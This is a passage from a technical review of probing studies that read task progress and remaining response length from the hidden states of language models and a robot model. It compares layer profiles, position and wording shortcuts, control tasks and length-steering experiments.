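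| Shrink the coordinate to a tenth | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Add g, with no copy | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Cancel 90% of the signal | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

With the lightest penalty, the probe recovers nearly everything if there is a faint copy of g and nothing extra if there isn't. In practice, a light penalty needs plenty of data to keep the probe from fitting noise.

Training the probes on more data also shows how much of a gap between layers is real. Every layer has the same number of coordinates, so with plain least squares, too little data can widen a gap between two layers but cannot create one. In the earlier example with best possible scores of 0.80 and 0.75, the measured gap would shrink from 0.10 with 5,000 examples to 0.056 with 25,000 and 0.051 with 100,000. It would settle at 0.05 because the late layer's best possible score is that much lower.

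Dividing each state by its own length can remove information about progress, because the length may itself vary with progress. In some settings, though, rescaling helps. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) moved probes on several layers from one model to another, and normalising each layer's states raised the median score from 0.712 to 0.735, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Differences in length between models therefore lowered these probes' scores, but only slightly.

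The settings that Merzouk and colleagues used show how training could affect a layer profile. They trained their main probes for 4,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0002, with an optimizer that moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so no weight could move by more than about 0.8 in total. Their explicit penalty on large weights was negligible, shrinking the weights by less than 1% over the whole run, but the limit on movement would act like a second penalty.

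A probe needs larger weights to predict hundreds of tokens from a layer whose states have small coordinates. If the single-layer probes on Qwen3-4B had the same settings, and the code did not rescale the labels or the states, the sweep may have favoured late layers, where the states are longer, and a real fall could have looked like a plateau. Retraining those probes on standardised states until the error stopped improving would show whether this happened. No progress study appears to have reported such a check, or to have varied the penalty or the amount of data by layer.

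### Removing next-token directions

If next-token content crowds the progress signal, taking that content out of the late states should change what a probe can read. Researchers choose a set of perpendicular directions, put them in the columns of a matrix U, and subtract the part of each state that lies along them:

h′ = h − U Uᵀ h

They then train a new progress probe on the edited states. Repeating this at a middle layer shows whether the effect is specific to late layers.

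Choosing which directions to remove is difficult. The output matrix has far more rows than a state has coordinates, and the rows usually span every direction, so removing them all would leave nothing. But most of the next-token information lies in a small share of the directions. Earlier work cited in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* found that a learned readout of the next token needs only 3% to 6% of a state's dimensions, or 75 to 150 directions in a state with 2,500 coordinates.

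The result also depends on whether researchers remove the directions that late layers write along or the ones that the output matrix reads. Suppose a late state has two coordinates, p + e + g and g, where the late layers have written the next-token content g equally into both. Removing that shared direction leaves only the difference between the coordinates, p + e, and a new probe scores 0.80. If the output matrix reads g from the second coordinate and researchers remove that coordinate instead, p + e + g remains and the score is 0.44, because the probe no longer has a separate copy of g to subtract. If the state never had a separate copy, removing the written direction also destroys the progress signal.

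Studies of other variables show why the probe must be retrained after each edit. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) estimated which directions encode the language of a text and removed them from the states. The accuracy of the probe trained before the edit dropped close to chance in some settings, while a new probe trained after the edit stayed above 99.7% in all of them. The edit had stopped the old probe from reading the language, but the information was still in the states.

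*Refit the Probe* (2026) went further, removing directions and refitting the probe until it failed or 256 directions were gone. In Pythia-160M, whose states have 768 coordinates, the score of a probe for parity (whether a count is odd or even) fell from 98.1% to 53.8% only after an average of 140 directions were removed. Removing 256 random directions instead lowered performance by 2.4% on the parity task but by 41.8% on a task with nested brackets. Removing that many directions deletes a third of the state, which does damage regardless of what the directions contain.

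A test of the progress signal would therefore need a comparison with the same number of random directions at the same layer. No one seems to have run such a test.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks, which are stricter than a plain shuffle. Each word gets one random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed by recognising the word and memorising its label. They define selectivity as the probe's score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

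They tested this on part-of-speech tagging, using states from an older language model called ELMo:

| Probe and layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The MLP scored a tenth of a point higher but was also much better able to memorise. Layer 1 gives slightly better accuracy but worse selectivity than layer 2, perhaps because the probe gets some of its accuracy by recognising words, which is easier in layer 1.

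Progress accuracy could fall in late layers because the probe relies on word cues that fade there. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that a word's identity becomes harder to read in later layers, while its grammatical form, such as tense, remains readable throughout. To test this explanation, researchers could assign each vocabulary token a random progress bin and train a control probe to predict these labels at every layer. If the control probe's accuracy stays level across layers, fading word cues cannot explain the fall in progress accuracy.

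If the control score falls too, the result is ambiguous. Word identity may fade in late layers for reasons unrelated to progress, and the control score depends on more than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) got 74.5% on a control task of this kind with a method that looked highly selective by other measures. The paper argues that the model's states can make random labels easy to learn, for example when they clearly encode each word's identity.

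Merzouk and colleagues ran two versions of the shuffled-label control on Llama-3.1-8B. The error was 66.5 tokens when they shuffled the remaining counts among all positions in a training batch and 67.6 when they shuffled them only within each response, compared with 34.5 for the probe trained on unshuffled counts.

Shuffling the remaining counts within each response leaves a probe nothing to learn except the response's average count, and the probe trained on shuffled counts did as well as predicting that average allows. So the real probe's advantage comes from tracking how the count changes within a response, not just from detecting which responses are long.

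These controls probably do not measure memorisation. Training passed over the data about four times, and shuffling within each batch would normally pair each state with a different wrong label each time, so the probe had no stable pairings to memorise. Both controls also used the all-layers probe, so they show that the signal is real but do not test the late layers on their own.

Probes may also use position in the text as a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests for this with two controls. Its probes predict whether a state copied from written reasoning will help a model answer a question immediately, and states from earlier positions help more often. One control gives each position a fixed random label, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.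 All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they use more than position. Nobody appears to have made layer profiles of either control for progress.

### Readable information and usable information

All six comparisons measure what an outside probe can read, not whether the model itself can use the same information. A probe can sometimes read it many layers away from where the model can use it.

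In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict the single-digit outputs of short Python programs. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to read the answer from the hidden state at the last position of the prompt. They also copied that hidden state into a second prompt, which contained the question but not the program, and ran the model's remaining layers. If the model gave the right digit, its later layers could use the state.

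In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe found the answer an average of 10.7 layers, or about 38% of the network's depth, before the model could use it. Some of this gap may come from lucky guesses at early layers, because the measure takes the first layer at which the probe is right. But the main results held when Chen and colleagues required two or three correct layers in a row.

Late layers sometimes made the final answer wrong even though both the probe and the model's remaining layers could produce the right digit from an intermediate state. Chen and colleagues call these cases overprocessed. The share of such cases rose from 25.4% in programs with two arithmetic steps to 47.5% in programs with four. Putting the earlier state back into a later layer corrected 47.8% of overprocessed cases on average.

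So late computation can damage information the model needs for its next token. This makes damage to a progress signal more plausible, since the next token usually depends much less on that signal. The comparison is limited because a wrong digit can displace the right one by competing with it for the output, and a progress estimate has no such direct competitor.

Information about the next token is also present many layers before the output matrix can decode it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* trained a linear adjustment for each layer and applied it to the state before the output matrix. In two models with 32 billion parameters, this readout ranked the model's eventual token first among roughly 100,000 candidates about 20% of the time from layer 1 onward. Without the adjustment, the output matrix recovered almost none of this information until the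 last layers. Part of the early success may come from simple word pairs, since the current token alone often narrows down the next one.

Much of the next-token information is already present in the middle layers, alongside the progress signal. The late layers mainly strengthen it and turn it toward the output matrix. If crowding makes progress harder to read in the late layers, the size and direction of the late updates are more likely to be responsible than the mere presence of next-token information.

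### What each explanation predicts

The table lists what each explanation predicts at a late layer where a linear progress probe has lost accuracy. "Copy" means a separate trace of the added content that a probe can use to subtract that content. The removal column gives the predictions for when researchers remove the directions along which late layers write next-token content. The control column refers to random labels fixed for each token.

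| Explanation | Nonlinear probe | Middle layer added | Middle probe reused, then retrained | Rescaling, lighter penalty, more data | Next-token directions removed | Control-task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | No help | Gain | Fails, and retraining does not help | No help | No firm prediction | Level |
| Crowding, no copy | No help | Gain | Weakens, and retraining does not help | No help | Falls | May fall |
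| Crowding, with a copy | No help | Gain | Weakens, but retraining helps | Gap closes | Level or better | May fall |
| Nonlinear re-encoding | Gap closes | Gain | Fails, and retraining does not help | No help | No firm prediction | Level |
| Shrinking relative to the state | No help | Gain | Works after correcting for scale | Gap closes | No firm prediction | May fall |
| Fading word cues | No help | Gain | Weakens, and retraining does not help | No help | No firm prediction | Falls |

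The table leaves out the possibility that the signal moves to other directions, because a newly trained linear probe would still pick it up and show no drop. Adding a middle layer should improve the results under every explanation, so that comparison can confirm that usable information is lost but cannot show why.

No single test reliably separates these pairs:

- **Erasure and crowding without a copy.** If removing next-token directions leaves the late score unchanged, crowding is unlikely. If the score falls, either explanation is possible, because the remains of an erased signal may lie along the same directions.
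- **Erasure and fading word cues.** A level control score rules out fading cues, but a falling one fits both, since word identity can fade independently.
- **Crowding without a copy and fading word cues.** Both can lower the control score, and both can lower the progress score after the removal of next-token directions.
- **Erasure and a complicated re-encoding.** If the new form is too complex for the MLP to learn, the signal looks erased.

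Researchers could separate erasure from crowding more directly by measuring what the late layers add to the hidden state. Subtracting the middle state from the late one gives the sum of the updates in between, and projecting that sum onto the middle-layer probe's weights gives the amount along the progress direction. If the layers erase the signal, this amount should fall as progress rises (−0.9p in the worked example). If they crowd it, the amount should vary widely but be unrelated to progress (g in the example). If they shrink the signal, the amount would also fall as progress rises, but a lighter penalty would restore the score. The calculation needs only stored hidden states and a trained probe, yet no progress study seems to have reported it.

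## Progress, position or something simpler: what the label lets a probe read

A progress probe can score well without reading any estimate of progress. Response lengths often fall in a familiar range, so a probe that reads position and has learned the typical length from its training data can predict the label fairly well. Some words also indicate roughly where in a response they occur.

These cues may fade with depth even if the model's forecast of the final length does not.

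### How far position alone can go

Suppose half of a model's responses are 200 tokens long and half are 400. At token 100, the label is 0.50 in a short response and 0.25 in a long one, so the best prediction from position alone is the average, 0.375. After token 200, only the long responses remain, so position determines the label exactly. Over all tokens, predicting from position gives an R² of 0.83 without any information about the particular response.

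Now suppose a late layer preserves the final length perfectly but encodes the position with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 40 tokens. Dividing that noisy position by the true length predicts progress with an R² of only 0.76.

| What the predictor has | R² |
|---|---|
| Exact position and exact final length | 1.00 |
| Exact position only | 0.83 |
| Exact final length, position blurred by 40 tokens | 0.76 |

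If a profile fell from 1.00 to 0.76 in this way, it would look like a serious loss of progress information, even though the length forecast would be intact.

There is little evidence on how the representation of position changes with depth in current models. In *LARFT*, the length of a finished response was readable from layer 2, which suggests that models encode position early. Voita and colleagues found that position affected hidden states less in the higher layers of a small next-word model. Neither Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues nor Merzouk and colleagues trained a probe for position itself at each layer, so their layer-by-layer results cannot separate the two ingredients of the label.

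The current word can be an even stronger cue. Merzouk and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to count down from a number to zero, and trained their all-layers probe on the results. Its estimates of the remaining token count were off by 4 tokens on average. On GSM8K the same probe was off by 88 tokens, compared with 70 for a constant guess. When the model counted up instead, the probe was off by 184 tokens, compared with 118 for a constant guess. The probe had probably learned to read the number just written, which nearly gives the remaining count in a countdown. When the model counts up, a larger number means that fewer tokens remain.

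### Rules that use only position and length

The simplest check on a progress probe is a rule that divides the current position by an average length and caps the result at 100%. If the assumed length is wrong, the rule's average error over a response is

error = (1 − shorter length / longer length) / 2

where the two lengths are the assumed one and the real one. With an assumed length of 300 tokens, the error is 16.7% of the response for a 200-token response and 12.5% for a 400-token one.

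Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues scored several such rules on the benchmark traces they used to test their probes. One rule uses the average length of all the traces, and two others use the mean or median length for the particular benchmark. A fourth calculates the total length implied by the fine-tuned model's previous progress report and extrapolates to the current position. The table gives average errors as a percentage of the trace, and the probes in it receive only the current token's state.

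| Predictor | Qwen3-0.6B, up to 16,000 tokens | Qwen3-0.6B, longer | DeepScaleR-1.5B, longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-layer probe | 26.5 | 15.0 | 39.8 |
| Middle-layer probe | 21.1 | 15.2 | 33.5 |
| Late-layer probe | 22.3 | 18.6 | 32.0 |
| Mean length, all traces | 24.1 | 23.9 | 36.0 |
| Mean length, same benchmark | 23.7 | 22.2 | 31.7 |
| Median length, same benchmark | 24.2 | 25.7 | 40.6 |
| Previous report, extrapolated | 22.7 | 32.0 | 31.3 |

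On Qwen3-0.6B's shorter traces, the middle probe beats the benchmark-mean rule, which needs only position and an average, by 2.6 points, and the late probe beats it by 1.4. The late probe thus keeps about half of the middle probe's advantage over that rule, even though this model's late probes kept most of the middle probe's accuracy when measured against random choice. A fall that looks minor against random choice could therefore be a large part of whatever the probes read beyond position. The exact share is uncertain with 388 traces.

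The comparison also slightly favors the rules. They use the average length of the test traces, which nobody would know in advance, while the probes learned from other problems and from traces written before fine-tuning.

On long DeepScaleR-1.5B traces, the late probe does better than the middle one, an apparent exception to the late fall. The last column matters here because neither probe beats the benchmark-mean rule, which is simple division. The difference between the probes is therefore little evidence of where the model represents progress.

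Some results for Qwen3-4B suggest a signal beyond position. A middle-layer probe had the lowest error on the model's long traces, ahead of every position rule. The best fine-tuned version of the model, trained to write progress percentages into its reasoning, had an error of 16.2% of the trace across the maths benchmarks, compared with 23.8% for the benchmark-mean rule. But fine-tuning could have created some of that ability, so the result doesn't prove that the original hidden states contained such a signal.

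On other data, a probe that read only position could get a nearly perfect score. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned models on 1,000 logic and reasoning puzzles from BIG-Bench Extra Hard. For one version of Qwen3-0.6B, estimating progress by dividing the position by the median length for each type of puzzle gave an average error of 0.8%, while the model's own reports were off by 24.2%. By the formula above, an error that small means traces for the same type of puzzle typically differed from the median length by less than 2%.

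Merzouk and colleagues used a stricter rule, which they call the exact countdown. A linear probe estimates the total length once, from the last token of the prompt, and the rule then subtracts one for each token generated. It combines exact position with a forecast for each question, but uses nothing from the answer's hidden states. The errors below are in tokens.

| Model and data | Constant guess | Exact countdown | Probe at every token |
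|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 91.7 | 82.9 | 66.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B, GSM8K | 124.3 | 94.5 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenThoughts-1k | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |

The probe beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the two were level in two, and the countdown was better in five. So on GSM8K, hidden states during the answer add information that position and an initial forecast don't supply. Llama's hidden states don't appear to add such information on the longer reasoning problems in OpenThoughts-1k.

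Even the initial forecast partly reflects the prompt's wording. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary improved on a constant guess by half as much as the prompt probe did.

Length rules can be hard to beat in related tasks too. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* trained probes to find the step at which a wrong solution became unrecoverable, meaning that resampled continuations almost never reached the right answer. The length rule used for comparison always picked a step at the same fraction of the trace. In Qwen3-4B, a probe trained for the task never beat this rule in ten runs. Averaging five probes beat it under one of two training settings, so the hidden states probably held some further information that single probes read too noisily.

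### Traces longer than the training range

If a probe relies on position, it should fail on responses longer than any in its training data. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues trained only on traces of up to 16,000 tokens, so any training trace that reached token 12,000 was at least 75% complete by then. A 24,000-token trace is only half complete at token 12,000, and a position-based probe would greatly overestimate its progress.

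The middle-layer probes all have larger errors on the longer traces:

| Model | Error in bins, up to 16,000 tokens | Error in bins, longer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 1.57 | 2.95 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.09 | 2.02 |

The DeepScaleR-1.5B probe's error of 2.95 bins is worse than the 2.5 bins from always choosing the fifth bin. To do worse than a constant guess, a probe must be systematically wrong, as it would be if it relied on position. Qwen3-0.6B's probe does much better and presumably also uses other cues. Long traces may also come from harder problems, so position may not fully explain the drop in performance.

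The same results are weak evidence against the idea that late layers lose mainly position and keep a robust forecast. If that were true, late probes would depend less on position and should lose less accuracy on long traces, where position is misleading. But they lose at least as large a share of their above-chance accuracy as the middle probes do. In Qwen3-0.6B, the middle probe keeps 76% of it and the late probe keeps 54%. In Qwen3-4B, the middle probe keeps 43% and the late probe keeps 39%.

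### Eight continuations from one prefix

Some of a probe's error does not depend on the layer it reads. When Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues generated eight continuations from the same partial trace, the progress labels differed even though the hidden state was the same. The labels deviated from their mean by 0.059 on average in DeepScaleR-1.5B, by a similar amount in Qwen3-0.6B, and by about half as much in Qwen3-4B. Relative to the progress value, the spread was 14.4%, 16.8% and 6.5% in these models, respectively, and it generally shrank as the trace went on.

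This uncertainty limits accuracy at every layer equally. For squared error, the limit separates out exactly:

expected error = variance of the label given the text + average of (best forecast − probe output)²

The best forecast is the average label over all possible continuations. A probe's error comes partly from the label's random variation around that average and partly from the gap between the probe's prediction and the average. Only the gap depends on the layer, so sampling noise can't make a profile fall across layers, however large it is.

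Label noise could affect how visible a fall is in different models. Where labels are noisy, even a perfect reading scores modestly, and losing part of the signal changes accuracy less. Qwen3-4B has both the least noise and the largest fall in accuracy between middle and late layers. Noise leaves most of the probe error in that model unexplained. The middle-layer probe is off by about 11% of the trace and the late-layer probe by about 13%, while the resampling deviation is under 3%, though it was measured on a different set of maths problems.

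### A robot model with two layer profiles

The clearest example of a probe succeeding through a simpler cue comes from π0.5, the robot model that Bhardwaj and colleagues studied. It passes camera images and a written instruction through an 18-layer language model called Gemma, and a smaller network generates the movements. The researchers used a published version trained on ten simulated tasks, such as putting a named fruit on a plate, and did no fine-tuning of their own.

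An ordinary linear probe on Gemma's first layer, layer 0, estimated the share of the movement sequence remaining with an R² of 0.95. The researchers then changed the object in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, but left the images and the robot's position unchanged. A robot that has nearly finished moving the pear has made no progress with the apple, yet the probe's output hardly changed. The probe had apparently learned how a scene usually looks at each stage of a task.

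That output is wrong about the instructed task, but "nearly finished" may be a fair description of the robot's behaviour if it goes on to deliver the pear. In a separate test on the fruit task, the robot still reached for the original fruit in all ten episodes after the researchers changed the word.

Bhardwaj and colleagues next trained probes to respond to the instruction. They paired each hidden state with one from the same moment under a changed instruction, and labelled the changed version 1, meaning the whole task remained. Training penalised the probe unless its two outputs differed by a margin that grew as the original task advanced. A second part of the training objective kept the outputs close to the labels.

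These probes had a very different layer profile:

| Gemma layers | R² for progress | Response to a changed instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Below 0 | About 0 |
| 5 to 6 | Rising | Rising |
| Middle and deep layers | 0.33 to 0.39 | About 0.30 |
| 17 (last) | Collapses | Collapses |

Layer 0 scores 0.95 with one kind of training and below zero with the other. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the images at some moment show that 60% of the original task remains. The label is 0.6 under the original instruction and 1 under the changed one. With one changed example for each original, a probe that reads progress perfectly from the images but has no access to the instruction does best by outputting 0.8 for both. Over a whole movement sequence, its R² on the original instructions is exactly 0. With five changed examples for each original, its R² falls to about −1.8.

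Early layers probably fail because they have not yet combined the instruction with the images. If the two make separate contributions to the state, changing "pear" to "apple" shifts a linear probe's output by a fixed amount, and the reverse change shifts it by the same amount in the other direction, so no set of weights can make both shifts positive.

Subtracting 0.33, the R² of the instruction-sensitive probe at layer 10, from 0.95 does not give the share of the signal that comes from vision, because the two figures come from different layers and ordinary progress probes already do worse at layer 10 than at layer 0. The training objectives differ too, and the label of 1 for a changed instruction is only a rough substitute for real progress on the new task. For the instruction-sensitive probe, the researchers also stretched the progress label away from the middle, so that 0.7 became about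 0.84 and 0.3 about 0.16. That adjustment alone raised the R² in the middle and deep layers from about 0.24 to about 0.34.

Even without the visual shortcut, the signal stays roughly level from the middle of Gemma until the final layer, where it collapses. The collapse resembles overwriting, but Bhardwaj and colleagues did not investigate its cause, and in this model a separate network produces the output that matters. The results therefore give little support to a gradual late decline like the one in text models at 86% depth.

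The robot's label has the same basic weakness as k/m. It measures elapsed time in successful demonstrations, so it can't distinguish time passing from the robot getting closer to the goal.

### The jump at "Wait"

Text models offer a more natural version of the instruction test. A model that writes "Wait" after an apparent answer is usually about to continue, so an estimate of the remaining length should rise. Merzouk and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, which wrote "Wait" 55 times in 1,287 GSM8K answers. The estimate from their all-layers probe rose by an average of 72.8 tokens between the preceding token and "Wait". At 5,500 comparison tokens from other answers, it fell by 0.7 tokens on average. The estimate rose at 95% of the "Wait" tokens and 48% of the comparison tokens.

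The comparison tokens came from similar positions and from answers on which the probe had similar errors, so position doesn't explain the jump. The word itself might explain it, because "Wait" tends to come before a long remainder in the training data. A linear probe can therefore add a fixed amount whenever the hidden state identifies the current token as "Wait". This could be especially easy for the all-layers probe, whose input includes the initial token vector. Among 7,938 different tokens, "Wait" produced the largest average rise.

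In the answer described earlier, which still had about 800 tokens to come, the estimate rose from 71 to 277 at "Wait" and stayed between 194 and 271 for the next six tokens. It had already risen from 7 to 71 over the two tokens before "Wait", the second of them a paragraph break. A weight on the current token alone would produce neither the earlier rise nor the high estimates afterward. But attention can bring the earlier "Wait" into later states, and a paragraph break is itself a sign that the answer isn't over.

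A better test would compare only uses of "Wait", some of which lead to a short check and others to a completely new solution. If the jump were larger before the longer continuations, the probe would be reading more than the word. Repeating the test at each layer would show whether the late layers lose the general response to the word or the finer distinction between continuations. GSM8K is probably too easy a dataset for this, since it gave only 55 cases, all in answers where the probe was already doing badly.

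### Separating position and wording from content

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a thorough set of controls in *ROM*. They wanted to detect when a reasoning model has reached a correct solution and is only repeating or checking itself. They ran 61 responses to maths problems through Qwen3-8B and kept the last 20 tokens before the end of the first correct solution in each response and the first 20 after it. A linear probe on layer 32, at about 89% depth, distinguished the two groups with 85.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. No response had tokens in both the training and test data.

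They then tried to reproduce or remove this result with simpler information:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | 85.9% |
| Token position, relative position and response length only | 50.3% |
| Hidden state with those three features regressed out | 86.4% |
| Hidden state, tokens matched on relative position | 86.1% |
| Hidden state, boundary positions swapped between responses | 48.5% |
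| Single words and word pairs only | 63.4% |
| Hidden state with those wording features regressed out | 84.6% |

The position-only result is less impressive than it looks, because the two groups are next to each other in the text and position could hardly distinguish them. The design's main strength is that it removes this shortcut before the probe is trained.

Wang and colleagues also tested stock phrases such as "so the answer is", which end both correct and incorrect attempts, though only a correct attempt completes the work. They trained a probe to distinguish the two kinds of ending from the 20 tokens that followed. The probe scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a classifier given only the words scored 0.54. Within the 11 responses that contained a failed attempt followed by a successful one, the probe scored 0.85, so differences between problems don't explain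 the result.

This is evidence that a late layer can contain information about the state of the work itself. But it comes from a single layer, so it doesn't show whether a middle layer would do better.

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) do compare depths in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*. They classified passages of mathematical reasoning into eight operations, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic, and found that the operations were easiest to distinguish in the middle layers. In Qwen3-8B, a classifier given only position scored 0.718 on the same scale, one given only the words scored 0.849, and a probe on hidden states scored 0.937. When the researchers compared only passages from similar parts of the trace, the probe still scored between 0.916 and 0.973. A signal can therefore peak in the middle layers even when position doesn't explain it.

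They also compared the hidden states of identical words that occurred in different operations. These states were mixed in early layers, separated in the middle and later ones, and became more mixed again in the last. Within a passage, the signal was spread fairly evenly over the tokens in the middle layers and became slightly more uneven near the end. If progress behaves similarly, a probe that reads one token at a time would be noisier in late layers. Averaging its outputs over neighbouring tokens should then reduce the fall, since progress barely changes over a few words.

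The controls in *ROM* don't transfer directly to progress probes, because relative position is the progress label and removing it would remove the target. Researchers can instead hold absolute position constant. At token 2,000, the label is 0.5 in a 4,000-token trace and 0.2 in a 10,000-token trace, so it varies only with the final length. Scoring each layer's probe at one position at a time would therefore measure only how well it forecasts that length.

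The existing results closest to this test come from probing the prompt, before the answer begins, so position in the answer can't help. Xie and colleagues found almost no difference between the middle and final layers of a small model. Dong and colleagues found a partial decline in several larger models, although they also trained on responses cut off at random points. Fading position information could account for the first result but would not easily explain the second.

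## Changing the signal at different depths

A probe can read progress from a hidden state even if nothing else in the model uses that information. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues call their probe results a "representation diagnostic" and do not conclude that the models track progress.

To find out whether a signal matters to the model, researchers have to change it and watch the output. The usual method is steering, which adds a vector to the hidden states while the model writes:

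h′ = h + α · w / ‖w‖

Here w is the vector of the probe's weights for that layer, ‖w‖ is its length, and α sets the strength of the push. If answers get longer or shorter, the computation after that layer responds to the direction, which a layer profile cannot show.

Steering a signal may change the length of an answer even if the model never uses that signal normally. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own steering experiment, summarising it as "usability is not use". To rule it out, researchers would have to remove the natural signal, or replace it with the signal from another point in a response, and check whether the model still stops at the right time.

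### Length steering at three layers

Merzouk and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions. They shifted the states at every position in layer 8, 16 or 24, using the same prompts and random seed for each strength. The table gives the typical length of an answer relative to the unsteered one and, in brackets, the share of answers that reached the 1,024-token limit.

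| Strength (α) | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 0.17 (0.0%) | 0.41 (25.3%) | 0.39 (0.0%) |
| −8 | 0.09 (0.0%) | 0.23 (0.2%) | 0.65 (0.0%) |
| −4 | 0.60 (0.6%) | 0.71 (0.0%) | 0.94 (0.2%) |
| 0 | 1.00 (0.5%) | 1.00 (0.5%) | 1.00 (0.5%) |
| +4 | 0.83 (0.8%) | 3.25 (67.1%) | 1.05 (0.7%) |
| +8 | 2.98 (82.5%) | 4.77 (99.9%) | 1.21 (2.1%) |
| +12 | 4.71 (100.0%) | 4.78 (100.0%) | 2.99 (58.0%) |

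At layer 24, the average answer length rises steadily from 155 to 283 tokens (0.65 to 1.21 times normal) as the strength increases from −8 to +8. At layer 8, however, a strength of +4 makes answers shorter, and at layer 16 the same strength makes two-thirds of the answers reach the length limit.

The researchers checked the quality of the text by measuring the probability the unsteered model assigned to each steered answer. Unsteered answers have an average loss of 0.18 per token, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 84%. At layer 24, the highest loss for pushes between −8 and +8 is 0.31, a token probability of 73%. At layer 8, a push of −12 raises the loss to 5.13, a token probability of 0.6%, so the text has largely broken down. This measure can miss some failures. At layer 8 with a push of +12, every answer runs to the length limit, yet the loss is only 0.24, perhaps because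 the model is repeating itself, which makes the text easy to predict. The researchers did not check whether steered answers were still correct.

The three layers may differ less than they appear to in the table. A push of −4 at layer 16 gives nearly the same length and loss as −8 at layer 24 (0.71 and 0.30, against 0.65 and 0.31), and a push of +4 at layer 16 resembles +12 at layer 24. Hidden states usually grow with depth, so a push of fixed size disturbs an earlier layer more. Layer 16 might therefore respond just as steadily to pushes between −4 and +4, which the sweep did not include. Setting the strength as a percentage of the typical hidden-state length at each layer would make the comparison fairer.

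The steering directions are also a problem. Merzouk and colleagues split the weights of their all-layers probe into one block per layer and steered each layer with its own block. They trained the blocks together, so the block for one layer may mainly correct for noise in another layer. A probe trained on layer 8 alone might give a different direction. The sweep therefore compares three parts of one probe rather than the best progress direction at each depth.

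The experiment has no random-direction control either. Merzouk and colleagues note that negative pushes shorten answers at layer 24 and positive ones lengthen them, as they would if the direction encoded length. But the effect of a small push is roughly proportional to its strength, so almost any direction that affects length will have the opposite effect when reversed, and about half of random directions would also have the expected sign. A larger effect than random pushes of the same size produce would count as evidence, but nobody has made that comparison here.

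The researchers chose layer 24 and the range from −8 to +8 after seeing the whole sweep. Statistical significance does not help justify the choice, because all 18 steered settings differ significantly from the unsteered one, including those where the text broke down.

In another steering experiment, Sun, Yan and Weng (2025, *ThinkEdit*) collected reasoning models' answers to 1,000 GSM8K problems and compared two groups: answers with more than 1,000 tokens of reasoning and answers with fewer than 100. They used the difference between the groups' average hidden states as a length direction at each layer. When they added or subtracted this direction at one layer at a time, the middle layers changed the length of the reasoning most.

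This is compatible with the results at layer 24. In Merzouk and colleagues' sweep, too, layer 16 generally had larger effects than layer 24, but they soon became uncontrollable. Sun and colleagues also scaled the push to the natural difference between long and short answers at each layer, so early layers did not get a disproportionate push. But their direction separates long responses from short ones and may not track progress within a response.

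### Pushes near the start of the network

In the robot model π0.5, Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the states at the first layer, layer 0, just enough to move that layer's probe reading by 0.2, a fifth of the task. They then read progress at each of the 17 later layers with that layer's own probe, and the readings did not change.

They also compared the steered robot's actions with the demonstration's actions a fifth of the task later. The two stayed far apart, so the push did not produce the intended behaviour. This comparison does not show whether the push changed the actions in some other way.

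It would be easy to conclude that later layers erased the boost, but the unchanged readings have a simpler explanation. If δ is the push and c is whatever change it causes in the later updates, the reading at a later layer j changes by

wⱼ · (δ + c)

where wⱼ holds that layer's probe weights. Suppose the later layers ignore the push, so that c is zero. The whole push is then still in the residual stream, but the reading changes only if the two probes point in similar directions. The states have 2,048 coordinates, and two unrelated directions in a space that large typically overlap by about 2%. The boost could therefore be fully intact and invisible to every later probe.

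The push was also the smallest one that could move the layer-0 reading by 0.2. Real progress through a task changes the images and many coordinates of the state, so the later layers may not have processed such a small, unusual change as progress. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe their result as narrow because they tried only one direction, one layer and one strength.

The signal may also actually be lost as it passes through the layers. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured how well added directions survive in a 12-layer text model. A vector added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction at the output, while one added in the last third kept up to eight-tenths. The last layer was an exception, as directions survived less well there. Vectors added later pass through fewer layers, which explains part of the difference. The difference could help explain both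 the robot result and the steadier steering at layer 24, but Oskin did not study progress.

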